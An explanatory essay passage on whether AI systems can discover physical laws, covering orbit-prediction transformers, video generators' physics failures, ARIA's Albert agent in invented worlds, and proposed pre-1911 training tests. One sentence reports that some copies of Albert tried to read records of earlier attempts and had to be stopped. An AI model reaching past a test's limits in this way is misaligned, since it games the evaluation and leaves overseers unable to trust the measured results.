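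The transformer predicted orbits very accurately. To test whether it had also learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further on a few examples of the force on a planet, then checked its predictions for other cases. A network that already represents motion in terms of forces should get these right, but this one did not. When a program searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces, the result was nonsense. *Can AI Achieve an “Einstein-Style” Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a feature in *Nature*, adds that the network produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

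More data of the same kind did not seem to fix the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that it occurred in a network about as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained on up to 20 billion symbols. That is about a thousand times the number of bits in three webcam frames, and all of the symbols describe the effects of gravity.

The experiment shows that a real machine can make good predictions without learning the right law, as Solomonoff's theorem allows in principle. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and a network can fit ellipses without representing forces. So the transformer may have learned something true about orbits that the test was not designed to detect.

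*From Kepler to Newton* reports a transformer that recovered Newtonian forces after its designers built in three assumptions. The network had to treat positions as continuous numbers, so that it represented nearby positions similarly. It also had to train on slightly inaccurate histories, so that it learned to keep small errors from growing. With these two changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. The third assumption was that the next position depends only on the immediate past. When the researchers limited the network's input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and representations of force appeared in the network.

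A short memory is enough because two successive positions give a planet's place and velocity. To predict the third, the network needs only the acceleration, which by Newton's law depends on where the planet is. Three frames are interesting for the same reason. A short memory is a simple enough assumption that a superintelligence would surely try it, but the researchers knew which answer they were looking for and had already tried versions that didn't find it. The orbits also showed the force law, since the pull on a planet weakens visibly with distance, while the pull on an apple near the ground stays almost exactly the same.

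### What video generators learn

Video generators are programs that produce realistic footage from a description or a few opening frames. Some of their developers hoped the programs would learn the laws of physics from the enormous amounts of film they train on.

Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether video generators could learn the laws of motion from simple simulated films of balls that rolled at a steady speed, collided or flew in arcs. They trained generators of different sizes on up to millions of clips, then gave them the opening of a new clip and measured how accurately they continued the ball's motion. The errors were tiny when the ball's speed and size were similar to those in the training films, but many times larger when they lay outside that range, and neither more data nor bigger networks solved the problem. The generators tended to change an unfamiliar speed to one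 from the training films. They seemed to be copying the most similar training example, with similarity depending more on colour than on speed.

These generators had no physics built in and could not experiment. The law "an undisturbed ball keeps its speed" would have passed the test at any speed. It takes very few bits to state, and an ideal reasoner would have found it from a handful of clips.

For the 2025 benchmark Physics-IQ, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real events, such as objects falling, liquids mixing and dominoes toppling. They filmed each event twice to measure how much two real takes differ. On a scale where matching a second real take scores 100%, the best video generator scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, although its films were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real ones. These scores are out of date, since current generators are much newer,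 but a film can look real without behaving correctly, so a convincing film is not enough to infer that its generator has learned a physical law.

A single short video can be enough to estimate physical quantities when somebody supplies the law, as Florian Hofherr and colleagues showed in 2023. In their method, the researchers write down the equation for the object's motion, such as that of a swinging pendulum with friction, and leave its constants blank. A neural network learns what the object and background look like, and the method adjusts the constants until the reconstructed video matches the real one. It needs no other training videos.

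A reasoner with a good stock of equations could do roughly this with the apple. One clip is enough to estimate the unknown values in a known law, though choosing the law takes far more than one clip. The reasoner would also face the same limit on scale. A pendulum's motion depends on gravity divided by the length of the string, so a video reveals that ratio, and the method can give the length only if somebody supplies the strength of gravity.

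### Worlds where a machine can experiment

All the systems described so far had to use whatever data people gave them. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the machine chooses its own experiments. Staff at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, wanted to know whether language models can find rules that appear nowhere in their training data, so they invented five small worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. The worlds resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a puzzle about causes and effects. Each has about five hidden rules and three to six instruments for acting on it and measuring it.

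ARIA's system, Albert, divides the work among copies of a language model. After one copy has explored the world, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks the most useful experiment, and a fourth carries it out. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run.

In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of the rules in those worlds were not found by any model. Scores had risen sharply in the six months before the report came out in June 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since.

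These results count against the view that language models can only repeat laws they have read. They somewhat overstate performance, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not subtract points for false rules. ARIA also had to stop Albert from reading the records of earlier attempts, which some copies had tried to do. ARIA has kept the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't easily judge how strange the rules are.

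Albert has two advantages over the reasoner at the webcam. It starts with everything a language model has learned about science, including how to design an experiment, and it can intervene. If two rules predict the same measurements, Albert can look for a setting where their predictions differ. The reasoner watching an apple cannot do this to distinguish Newton's law from a constant push.

### Training a model on the world before Einstein's theory

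In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different test at a summit in New Delhi. Researchers would train a language model only on text written by 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

A library from 1911 would give the model much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity. He had published special relativity in 1905 and the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, although his value was half the correct one. The library would also contain Riemann's geometry, the unexplained 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit, and Loránd Eötvös's measurements, which showed that different materials fall at the same rate to about one part in 20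 million. It would lack only Einstein's last four years of work on the theory, which were the hardest but left him very little to guess.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the test harder by ending the training text at 1900. According to the website AI Productivity, his model has 3.3 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and trained on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, from old books and newspapers. He filtered out every mention of relativity and quantum mechanics, then gave the model extra training on about 2,600 physics texts by authors such as Newton and Maxwell. He also used about 53,000 examples to teach it to answer questions.

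Zhang reports that Hla then described experiments that had puzzled physicists around 1900 and asked the model to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, and the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. For gravity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which supplies the most important idea in his theory. The model mostly failed. It wrote plausible sentences in the style of its sources but did not develop its occasional good guesses.

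The failure is weak evidence about larger models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models trained on historical text, ranging from 340 million to 13 billion parameters. The leading modern models are probably hundreds of times larger than Hla's, but there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model that size properly.

It is also difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the 13-billion-parameter model in that comparison, which they trained on text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for a test of general relativity, but they want to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. Zhang reports that their model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because the dates on old documents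 are often wrong. If a model trained on text up to 1911 did produce Einstein's equations, researchers would first need to check whether its training data included a later textbook with the wrong date.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a language model could pass at all. His paper *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) argues that Einstein must have found his theory by abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy reasons that Einstein had too few observations for induction, which generalises from many observations, and couldn't have used deduction, which starts from axioms, because the axioms were what he had to find. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction. He proposes giving them realistic simulations of the physical world to reason with.

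If, as Zahavy argues, the observations available in 1915 were too few to produce general relativity by generalisation, three frames of the apple certainly are. However, an ideal reasoner already has every computable theory on its list and only has to rank them, so it doesn't need a separate ability to jump to a new theory. For a real machine, the jump is a guided search through theories nobody has written down, and Zahavy doesn't show that a neural network can't do that.

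Einstein also had few data, but they were strong, because one good measurement can rule out many theories. When he and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of general relativity on Mercury in 1913, it accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds a century by which the planet's perihelion advances beyond the Newtonian prediction. He later listed that failure among his reasons for abandoning that version.

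Machines have since done things that look rather like jumps, at least in mathematics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that used techniques from two fields to disprove a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Anthropic's Fable, which found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, called the Erdős result real conceptual progress but noted that it combined ideas already in the literature.

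Shalyt and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet discovered a new physical principle or mathematical framework. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which new ideas deserve years of work, not to a lack of creativity. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. By the same reasoning, a large enough search could satisfy the weakest reading of the apple claim, which only requires the superintelligence to write general relativity down somewhere.

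Even a clear success on the 1911 test would not support the claim about three frames. It would show that a machine can reach general relativity from the records of a civilisation that had spent centuries measuring planets, magnets and light. Einstein already showed that those records were enough. Hla's small model trained on tens of thousands of times as much data as three webcam frames contain, and much of it described the results of experiments that no one could do with a webcam.

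In a closer test of the apple claim, researchers would train a model on mathematics alone, show it three frames without any text about the physical world, and ask for a ranked list of theories. Nobody appears to have tried this. Keeping physics out of the training data would be difficult, because mathematicians developed much of calculus to describe falling bodies and planets, and mathematics textbooks use many examples of both.
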